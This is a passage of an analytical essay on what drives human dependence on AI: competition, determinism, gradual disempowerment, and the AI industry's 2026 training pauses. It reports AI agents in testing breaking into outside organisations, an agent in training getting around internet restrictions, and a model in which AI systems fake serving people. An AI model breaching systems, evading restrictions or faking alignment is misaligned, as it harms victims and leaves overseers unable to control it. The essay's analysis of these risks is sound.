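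In March 2026, a California state court jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The verdict does not bind other juries, and damages alone do not force a company to redesign its apps. Families have also sued chatbot makers. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle several of these cases, so no jury decided whether the product's design was at fault.

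Negligence law may therefore encourage doctors to rely on a machine while discouraging companies from making people rely on an app. In both cases, the pressure comes from an injured person, such as a patient with an undetected bleed or a teenager who became ill, who can point to someone who should have acted differently. There is no such plaintiff when a hospital's radiologists slowly lose their skill or a student never learns to write, so lawsuits are likely to reduce dependence only when it makes somebody visibly ill or unsafe.

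### What changes when only the rules change

The clearest measurements of how changing a rule affects people's judgments, with the technology held constant, come from the mock jurors. The share who found the radiologist at fault fell by about 22 percentage points when he had to read the scan before seeing the AI's result. This was a change in hospital procedure, which a legislature or professional body could make compulsory. It changed who would be blamed, but nobody has yet shown that it changes what radiologists can do without AI.

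The Australian government could end Robodebt's income averaging without changing the software. It is much harder to tell whether rules can restore a skill or prevent its loss, because skills take years to lose or rebuild and few governments measure them.

The delay to the European duties gives hospitals until August 2028 to test how well their radiologists read a random set of scans without AI. They could repeat the test a year or two after the duties begin. If hospitals were also randomly assigned to require either a first reading without AI or only a final signature, the results would show whether the wording of an oversight rule affects skill. Radiologists at a hospital that required only the signature might get worse at reading scans even if the hospital complied fully with the law.

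## Whether competition forces institutions to follow the technology

A hospital could decide on its own to have its radiologists read every scan before seeing the AI's answer. But the extra reading costs money, and a rival that skips it can charge less. If insurers send their patients to the rival, the first hospital will have to drop the practice or close.

If competition forces institutions to follow the technology, it is much harder to blame them for dependence. Managers, professions and legislatures make the choices, but they may be able to keep only the ones that the technology makes profitable or a source of power. Urging them to choose better would then achieve very little, because those who did would lose to their competitors.

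### What people mean by technological determinism

Critics often use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, and it covers several claims. The political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990). The first is that people have come to judge everything by efficiency and no longer ask whether the efficient method serves their other goals. The second is that technologies have large effects that nobody foresaw. The third and most demanding is that the laws of nature and the existing technology leave society only one way to develop, whatever people want. Bimber thought only the third deserved the name, because the first describes people's values and the second shows that they predict badly, and neither implies that they have no choice.

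The Finnish accounting firm fits the two weaker claims. Its managers cared about costs, and nobody foresaw what would happen when they replaced the program. But they could have kept an accountant's skills current, so the case doesn't support the claim that only one outcome was possible.

Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, also distinguishes several versions. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he describes "technological politics", in which people pursue political aims through design. For example, the straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. He uses "technological momentum" to mean the inertia of an existing system. Once Americans had built spread-out cities, it became hard to create dense, walkable centres. This momentum produces dependence,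 but it doesn't explain why people built the cities that way.

### Competition as the mechanism

Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s described technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Later historians and sociologists objected that any actual decision involves only people with interests and ideas. Dafoe accepts that people make the decisions, but he thinks these scholars were wrong to dismiss the large patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. He cites farming, which spread even though it probably worsened the typical person's health for a very long time.

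Dafoe's explanation is competition. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Technology only opens the door, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". This should worry people because, as the farming example shows, competition spreads whatever makes a group powerful, even if it makes most of the group's members worse off.

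This process takes longer when the advantage is smaller. Suppose a firm that automates heavily grows by 7 per cent a year and a more cautious rival of the same initial size grows by 5 per cent. The first firm will take about 37 years to become twice as large as the second. If the first firm grows by 30 per cent a year instead, it will take just over three years. In the meantime the cautious firm can survive, and its managers may believe they are free to choose how much to automate.

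Dafoe therefore expects determinism to hold better for whole economies over long periods than for one organisation over a few years. Even if studies find large differences in how individual firms use the same software, all the firms may still be moving in the same direction. If a well-run firm has avoided dependence for five years, that is evidence that avoiding it is possible, but only weak evidence that the firm will keep doing so.

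### From competition to loss of control

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Handing work to machines gives a large advantage to whoever does it.
2. Competition is strong enough to displace those who abstain.
3. The most advantageous way to use the machines is one in which people give up control.
4. So institutions that keep people in control will disappear or change, whatever their members want.

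An institution already depends on AI if it would lose its customers or its independence by not using it. A large advantage from AI and strong competition are therefore enough to make institutions dependent. But people might still direct and correct the machines they cannot do without, so loss of control follows only if the most advantageous way to use AI involves giving up that control.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the boldest version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that whatever anyone chooses now, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". This comes close to the claim that Bimber thought deserved to be called determinism.

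Part of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that the world still uses to smelt aluminium, without knowing of each other's work. They also argue that isolated societies develop similar technologies. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, cities on street grids and tax officials, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been separate from the Spaniards' for more than 10,000 years.

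Barnett and colleagues then argue that machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that help them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of rooms people can clean depends on the number of cleaners. A company that builds a thousand cleaning robots can clean a thousand rooms with no one present. They expect the same to happen in almost every job and think people should welcome it.

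Their historical evidence is mainly about invention. It gives good reason to think that if one laboratory declines to build a useful system, another will. It is much weaker evidence about how many people must then use the system, or on what terms. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows. A society can evidently know about a useful device and go without it for centuries. This is consistent with Dafoe's account, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts to compete against. They also lost their empire within about two years of Cortés's arrival, though smallpox and his local allies probably mattered more than any Spanish invention.

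Drago also complains that the argument is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology unusually early, as they did when they went to the Moon, Mechanize can say that it gave no decisive advantage. If they never develop one that was possible, Mechanize can say the same. The complaint is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do offer one criterion that can be applied in advance, whether a good substitute exists. They say that governments could restrict nuclear power because people could burn coal and gas instead. But for human cloning, they say that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That may be true, but it means that cloning can't count as evidence against their argument within the lifetime of anyone now debating it.

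Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models that work for individual users. He objects that people who believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This misses the position of Barnett and colleagues, who say that people can still hasten full automation and that its benefits make this worth doing.

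### How quickly the advantage arrives

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the much slower process of changing how organisations work to use those products. American factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, for example, gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. If AI follows this pattern, a hospital that adopts it late may lose little for years, and legislators will have time to see what is happening.

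The pattern probably varies widely by type of work. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, AI was writing most code changes within a year of management setting its target. Software developers can test code within minutes and need no permission to change their methods, while hospitals and courts have to satisfy regulators, insurers and people who can sue. So the normal-technology view seems right about medicine and too optimistic about software. Even in software, developers' output rose by about half after they adopted AI, a large advantage but not enough to put a slower rival out of business in a year.

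Drago doubts that full automation will always beat tools that assist people. He compares these tools to solar panels, which were once far too expensive to compete but became cheaper as governments subsidised them and manufacturers made more. He expects AI tools for individuals to improve similarly, though he isn't certain, because there are many more individual customers than firms and companies can learn from them faster. He also thinks the opportunity may close, since people who have lost their jobs can't pay for the tools that would have kept them employed. The solar comparison only partly supports his case, because a solar panel competes with a coal plant on price and doesn't have to be slowed down to keep a human involved. An assistant that needs its user's attention would still be limited by the number of users, as in the vacuum cleaner example, unless human judgement added enough to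 make up for it.

### How strong the competition is

Even when a technology gives a large advantage, it displaces institutions that don't adopt it only if they have to compete to survive. A translation agency that doesn't use AI may lose its clients in a year, while a state school may keep its pupils either way. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between countries varies too. When it is stronger, leaders fear attack or coercion and are more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of new technology. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means that the pressure to adopt a technology doesn't depend on the technology alone, and that the same invention should spread more slowly when countries compete less.

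People can also write the rules of a competition so that nobody gains by giving up control. Professional Go, for example, bans AI during games. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges all halt trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall by 7 per cent. An exchange that stopped alone might lose business to the others, but the rule applies to all of them, so none is put at a disadvantage. Such rules are much harder to make between countries, which have no common authority to enforce them.

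Nuclear weapons are a good test because Barnett and colleagues chose the example themselves. They say that the true test of human control is a technology with no substitute, and that many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. No technology offers a clearer military advantage, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and more than 180 have promised by treaty not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. South Africa built six, dismantled them around 1990 and has survived as a state without them.

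Determinists can reply that many of the countries that abstain, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American weapons for protection, so they have not really done without nuclear weapons. They can also point out that Russia invaded Ukraine after it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though Ukraine had never had full control of them, and that nobody has persuaded the largest nuclear powers to disarm. The record supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that people will not forgo such a technology entirely. But it counts against the further claim that each institution must adopt it or disappear, because most countries have neither built nuclear weapons nor disappeared.

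Restraint would be harder with AI than with uranium enrichment in one important respect, because anyone who has a trained model can copy it, whereas enriching uranium requires large plants that inspectors can look for. But training the most capable models requires enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. An agreement to limit training is therefore more plausible than one to limit use, even though dependence comes from use.

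### Whether the winning form of use gives up control

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether some technologies require a particular social order. He distinguished the strong claim that a technology cannot work without certain social conditions from the weaker claim that it is more compatible with some conditions than others. He thought the strong claim was true of the atom bomb, because any country that has one must keep it under a centralised chain of command. Advocates of solar energy made the weaker claim that it suits a decentralised society, though a large company or an authoritarian state can also build solar farms.

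Winner's example counts against the view that powerful technology always leads people to give up control. The United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely, yet both kept tight human control over launching their nuclear weapons, because a weapon that might go off by itself endangers its owner. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with locks that need a code. However, very few people held this control, and the speed of missiles left them only minutes to use it.

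Winner also warned against assuming that a technology requires the same things of society as it does inside a workplace. A ship in a storm may need a captain whom everyone obeys, but the country that owns the ship does not need a dictator. Similarly, in automated trading, a firm has to delegate individual decisions because a trader who approved each order would be too slow, but the exchange can still stop the market. Whether AI requires people to give up control therefore depends on whether they want to control each decision or the system as a whole.

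Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of AI systems because uncontrolled systems make expensive mistakes. The history of self-driving cars fits this view. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise after one dragged an injured woman along a street. The more cautious Waymo kept expanding. But a crash is visible, and the company pays for it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review of code became rarer as output grew, and nothing went wrong that the company could measure. Competition is likely to preserve control where losing it quickly costs the company money, and to erode it where the harm comes later or falls on someone else.

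### How much independence survival requires

Competition may also favour people who can manage without AI, because AI sometimes fails. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model how much of this independence natural selection would preserve. Each person in the model either maintains the ability to do without AI or relies on it. Staying independent uses resources, so independent people have fewer children in normal times, but they are the only people who have children when AI fails.

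A population in which everyone relies on AI dies out at the first failure. One in which everyone stays independent falls behind in the long stretches between failures. Lo and Zhao look for the share of independent people, f, that gives the fastest long-run growth. If p is the chance of a failure in each human generation and c is the fraction of children that independence costs, they need to maximise:

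p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

The first part is growth when AI fails and the second is growth when it works, each weighted by how often that happens. The best share of the population to stay independent is p/c, or everyone if p is larger than c. If people who stay independent have 30 per cent fewer children and the chance of failure is 6 per cent, selection favours a population in which 20 per cent stay independent.

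This result contradicts the simplest form of determinism, since competition never eliminates independence completely as long as AI can fail. But the share of independent people that maximises growth may be too small for people to keep control. Lo and Zhao assume that people control AI systems by restricting the spread of those that don't serve them, and that this restriction is weaker when fewer people are independent. In their example, serving people reduces an AI system's growth by a fifth. If everyone were independent, people could halve the growth of systems that didn't serve them. People must cut that growth by more than a fifth for the systems that serve them to grow faster, so more than 40 per cent of people must be independent.

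Whether that happens depends on how reliable AI is. Lo and Zhao call one cycle of training and deploying AI an AI generation and estimate that a human generation contains 25 to 120 of them. The following figures apply their formula to the low end of that range, with independence still costing 30 per cent:

| Chance that AI fails in each AI generation | Chance of a failure in each human generation | Share who stay independent | Enough for control? |
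|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 74% | Yes |
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 16% | No |

More reliable AI leaves people less able to control it, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation across a whole population. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. With 64 or more AI generations per human generation, even reliable AI would fail often enough to keep the independent share above 40 per cent.

Having more power over AI would not always help either. Lo and Zhao also consider people who sometimes misjudge which systems serve them. Suppose they misjudge one system in ten, and serving people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent while faking it reduces growth by 15 per cent. Then only penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent favour systems that serve people. With weaker penalties, systems do better by ignoring people. With stronger ones, systems that serve people lose so much from mistaken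 punishment that faking becomes the better strategy.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their assumption that only independent people have children after a failure is extreme, and human evolution is far too slow to explain what offices do in a decade. The reasoning may apply better to firms, which grow, fail and copy one another within years. Firms would probably keep even less independence than the formula suggests, because managers often leave before a rare failure comes and a government may rescue a large firm that did not prepare. Although competition decides the outcome in their model, Lo and Zhao conclude that people may need institutions to preserve more independence than individual incentives would.

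### The pauses of 2026

AI companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, and each says its technology could be dangerous. Their behaviour in 2026 is therefore a partial test of whether an institution can hold back while its rivals continue.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, under which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to what Dafoe's mechanism predicts, because the company kept its commitment only for when it could pause without losing its position.

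The summer's events fit the mechanism less well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

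OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Associated Press, the company paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within set limits during internal tests.

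*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither company committed to slowing down on its own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

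Governments could have removed the difficulty by slowing every company at once, but the American government declined to. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed that month to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to limit development.

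Determinists can cite much of this record as evidence. The pauses in August lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Rivals did not wait for one another, as Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on the 30th, after OpenAI had paused again. By calling for coordination, the executives also concede that a company expects to fall behind if it slows down alone.

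Those who put institutions first can reply that OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in the middle of the race, though no law required it to. It gave up a potentially lucrative release because it could not control the product. This is evidence against the claim that the most advantageous form of use is always the one with the least control, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that uncontrolled systems are bad for business. Trump's refusal also does not show that governments have no choice, because he did not try to slow AI companies, though a president who tried might have failed.

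The strength of the competition will be clearer once customers have had time to react. If OpenAI loses many of them to companies that kept training, and shortens its next pause as a result, that would be strong evidence for Dafoe's mechanism. If most customers stay, companies may have more freedom than their executives believe. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that delay can matter even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada gained its independence slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died in India's transition. A pause of a few weeks is much shorter than Canada's transition, but it may be long enough to repair a faulty safeguard.

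All these pauses followed incidents in which AI systems did something their makers had not authorised. The companies had to explain the break-ins to victims, reporters and legislators, so they had strong reasons to act. No company paused because its customers were becoming unable to work without its product. This dependence brings in revenue, and a company that tried to reduce it would give its competitors an advantage and could not point to any incident it had prevented.

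## How the causes reinforce one another across the economy, culture and the state

A company whose customers depend on its product can spend some of the revenue on persuading legislators and the public not to restrict it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds the best-known account of a slow loss of human control around this kind of feedback. In this account, people hand over work and decisions because each handover benefits them, and eventually they cannot take them back. This can happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting it.

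### The argument in six claims

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting, buying or striking, and they also have influence simply because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
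4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all three fail together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps for good.

The most original idea here is that people have influence just by being needed. A shopper in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly work for pay, and she can pay them mainly because somebody needs her work. Labour income is about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI did nearly all the work, she would lose her wages, and firms would do better by serving whoever had the money instead.

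Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders. In culture, the harm an idea can do is limited because it loses its believers if it harms them enough. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade its members to have children, once numbered several thousand and now have only a handful of members. If AI systems could keep an idea in circulation, it could survive whatever happened to the people who believed it.

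Sharma and colleagues connect this argument to everyday chatbot use. They expect people to compete first against teams of people working with AI assistants, and only later against AI alone. If these teams work faster but their output poorly reflects their members' values, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still hold every job. So far, their data offer little evidence of this in the workplace, because conversations about software development, the largest use of Claude, rarely showed much potential to disempower the user.

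### What oil states show

Rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people's work, are the nearest thing to a real test of whether governments neglect people they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of governments that provide for citizens but give them little say.

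Norway has earned a fortune from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it had oil. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries from before they had oil and found that it generally does not. The oil states are therefore only modest evidence for the argument, and they suggest that a country's earlier institutions matter a great deal.

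### One loop, followed through

Suppose several insurers replace most of their claims staff with AI and save a combined 500 million dollars a year. Legislators propose requiring a person to decide every disputed claim. The insurers spend 10 million dollars on lobbying and advertising against the rule. The proposal fails, and they automate disputed claims as well. The insurers then have more money to fight the next proposed rule, while their former staff can no longer strike and have less money to give to a campaign for it.

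| Step | What drives it | What could break it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can settle claims as well as staff | Technology | Very little, once the system exists | Measured for some tasks |
| Insurers replace their staff | Incentive | Taxes on AI work, or lower taxes on wages | Measured for earlier machines |
| Insurers spend part of the savings on influence | Incentive | Limits on political spending | Firms' spending is partly public, but not how much of it comes from automation |
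| Legislators reject the rule | Political choice | Pressure from voters and unions | Documented in other industries |
| Later automation meets weaker resistance | All three | Income and political influence that do not depend on having a job | Conjecture |

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. AI may have a different effect. The software company that doubled its output with AI ended up with more people reviewing code, so a firm that saves labour does not always employ fewer people.

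Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of the political steps, since it spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. AI companies have a similar interest in opposing some regulation. But Kulveit and colleagues do not measure whether money saved through automation buys rules that allow more automation, which the loop requires.

Even a real feedback loop can level off. Suppose that automating 10,000 jobs pays for enough influence to allow another 5,000 to be automated, which in turn allows 2,500, and so on. The total would approach 20,000 jobs. If each round were 90 per cent as large as the one before, the total would approach 100,000. Opposition that cut that ratio to 60 per cent would reduce the total to 25,000. If each round were at least as large as the last, automation would continue until no jobs were left. The outcome therefore depends heavily on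 the strength of the feedback. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect feedback but does not estimate its strength.

A government could weaken the loop at whichever step is easiest. Strict limits on political spending might work even if nobody could slow the technology. But these limits would stop only the feedback, and the insurers would still replace staff to save money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively, building AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and collecting statistics on how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it. They say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

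A token tax would charge for the small units of text that AI models process. *Token Taxes* recommends that governments pass one early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The timing makes sense, but a government that relied on this tax would earn more as AI did more of the work, which would put it in much the same position as a government that relies on oil revenue.

### Why neither simple answer fits

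Kulveit and colleagues name machines that compete better than people as the central driver, but they attribute firms' adoption of these machines to more than technology. One technical reason is that a firm can copy an AI system in minutes but needs years to train a person. Competition also drives out firms that don't adopt them. The other reasons concern regulation and training.

Governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. An American employer who pays a clerk 50,000 dollars also owes about 3,800 dollars in payroll tax. An AI system that did the same work for 52,000 dollars would therefore cost less than the clerk, but only because of the tax.

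People also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace. Some Canadian medical students avoided radiology for this reason. If enough students did this, hospitals would run short of radiologists and depend more on AI, even if it never became as good as the students had feared.

The process would stop without capable machines, but different taxes or training could change how far it goes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, still calls Kulveit and colleagues' argument essentially deterministic, because the people in it adapt to AI and hardly ever fight it. This criticism is fair to their account of politics but less fair to their economics, where incentives and rules explain much of the outcome.

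### Whether institutions optimise human judgement away

A bolder version of the argument is that institutions will remove human judgement because it is slow and expensive. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, imagines governments after the arrival of AI that can do nearly all mental work. In this scenario, systems built to attract attention fill the news with whatever causes outrage, so officials have to react quickly. Deliberation then looks like a harmful delay. Officials delegate more to AI and gradually lose the ability to challenge it, until citizens can still vote but their votes have little effect.

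Sahoo models this loss with an equation:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − α)

In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates all its decisions to AI loses 8 per cent of its capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations each year, or 17 per cent in years when it doesn't use that capacity. If it never uses the capacity, less than 4 per cent is left after 18 years. In the simulations, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 years with faster ones.

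These figures are not reliable forecasts. Sahoo's equation has no term for hiring or training, so it assumes, rather than shows, that lost capacity can never recover. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, relearned their work in a year or two. The evidence for the rates is also weak. One of the works Sahoo cites for how fast unused skills fade, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about short-term memory and argues against decay over time.

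Sahoo also tests the model on American federal spending, and reports that prevention spending fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because the government spent more than 2.5 trillion dollars in 2007. AI also had little to do with budgets for most of that period.

It is easier to support the more modest claim that removing human judgement sometimes leads to a loss of control. The software company let human review shrink as output grew, and the Australian government stopped having officials check Robodebt notices to save money. But removing human judgement can also improve decisions. Collins (2026) notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields, and he wants society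 to have those benefits. A hospital that let a formula predict which patients will return might make fewer mistakes. It would lose control only if nobody there could still tell when the formula had stopped working, or replace it.

### Which came first

Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions that work fairly well and ask what AI will do to them. A rival view holds that schools, news media and governments had become worse at informing people and responding to them before AI arrived, so dependence on AI develops easily. On this view, people who reason less well are quicker to let AI think for them, and weak institutions do not stop them.

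There is some evidence of earlier decline, at least in the United States. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans in the lowest literacy band rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, which is too early for chatbots to be the cause. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. However, average and rich citizens wanted the same thing on most of these questions.

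None of this shows that decline leads to dependence on AI. Pew Research Center surveys have found that better-educated Americans are more likely to use ChatGPT, the opposite of what a simple version of the rival view predicts. That view could still be right if less educated people use AI less often but find it harder to do without once they start.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, arguing that people form their values through it and then use those values to govern the economy and the state. On this view, a distorted culture produces bad politics, then bad regulation, then more AI, which distorts culture further. The paper claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections in this way, but cites only a 2014 essay in support.

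Researchers could test the two main orderings by looking at timing. They could track how many planted errors staff catch at government agencies that adopt the same AI system in different years, starting several years before the first adoption. If staff at each agency begin to catch fewer errors only after it adopts the system, that supports Kulveit and colleagues. If they were already catching fewer before adoption, and the agencies in the worst condition later find it hardest to work with the system switched off, that supports the rival view. Measuring use alone would mislead, because effective governments often adopt technology early. Denmark's government, for example, is widely seen as effective, and it moved its official post online years ago.

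Both orderings could be partly true, but they imply different priorities. If AI does the damage, a law that limits delegation may be enough. If institutions were failing already, regulators may be too weak to enforce it, and rebuilding them and the schools has to come first.

### Backlash and labour politics

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or freedom usually resist, and societies differ in how they respond. People may react to the mere expectation of powerful AI in ways that change how companies develop it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that the technology's approach causes before the technology arrives.

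History shows that resistance is likely, but not that it will succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, delayed mechanisation only briefly, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. American screenwriters were more successful in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won them a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal, supported by large technology companies, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That vote is evidence against any version of the loop in which money reliably buys weaker rules.

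The strike also illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The writers won because studios needed scripts, and a studio that could make films without writers would lose nothing from a strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow. Resistance is therefore likely to work best before replacement is complete. Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance will be, and accepts that disempowerment might proceed quietly for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

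*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argues, by contrast, that much of the work can wait, because people will understand a slow problem better once it has begun and will have better AI to help them solve it. Davidson is probably right that people will know more, but if the gradual disempowerment argument is correct, they may have less power to act on what they know.

### Who owns the machines

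Davidson also doubts that people would lose economic power at all. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI did earn. He expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands and thinks it much less likely that everyone would lose it. That is little comfort to most people, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90 per cent of the shares that households hold. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that an overall measure of human influence does not show how that influence is distributed among people.

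A government could spread ownership more widely. Alaska has done this on a small scale since 1982 by paying every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. But since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the legal formula provides.

Kulveit and colleagues object that such proposals assume one system will fix a problem in another. If wages disappear, people expect the state to redistribute money. The state would then have power over citizens who depend on its payments, just when it no longer needed their taxes. If people ask the state to protect culture from AI, it gains power over what they read and believe. Private fortunes are not safe either, because owners need a state to enforce their property rights. The paper also cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

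This reply shows that such remedies are risky, but not that they must fail. Pensioners no longer work and live largely on state payments, yet politicians rarely dare to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. But pensioners may be safer than a whole population without work would be, since today's workers expect to become pensioners and want the system to last.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether leaders could stop the loss of human power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats this loss as the default outcome even if AI does what its users and developers want. Davidson replies that only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states, and that if they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control and could agree to stop.

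But he also describes how this could fail. In a market with hundreds of AI products, customers might come to prefer advisers that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and then treat anyone who warned them as an enemy. The evidence on today's chatbots is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked a more sycophantic chatbot, but Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

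## What the source of dependence implies for the long-run future

Even if leaders ignored every warning and most people lost their influence, the loss might last anywhere from ten years to ten thousand. In Jedlička's summary, the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is effectively irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could lose their influence gradually and without a disaster, but they set a higher standard for calling the loss permanent, which is that no realistic way of restoring that influence remains. Evidence that people are handing over decisions does not show that they could never take them back.

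The source of dependence seems to matter here because some causes look easier to undo than others. A firm can change its bonus scheme within a year, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build language models. Still, it is too simple to treat dependence as a threat to the long-run future if technology causes it and a passing nuisance if institutions do, partly because people have less reason to act on a danger that nobody can reduce than on a smaller one that they can.

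### How likely, how bad, how long and how changeable

People who call lasting dependence a serious problem may mean that it is likely, that it would be bad, that it would persist, or that present choices could still change it. Some of these can be true without the others. Societies have depended on writing for thousands of years, but few people think this is bad. The Finnish accounting firm's loss of skill did damage but lasted only a year or two, and a list of what the old program did could have prevented much of it.

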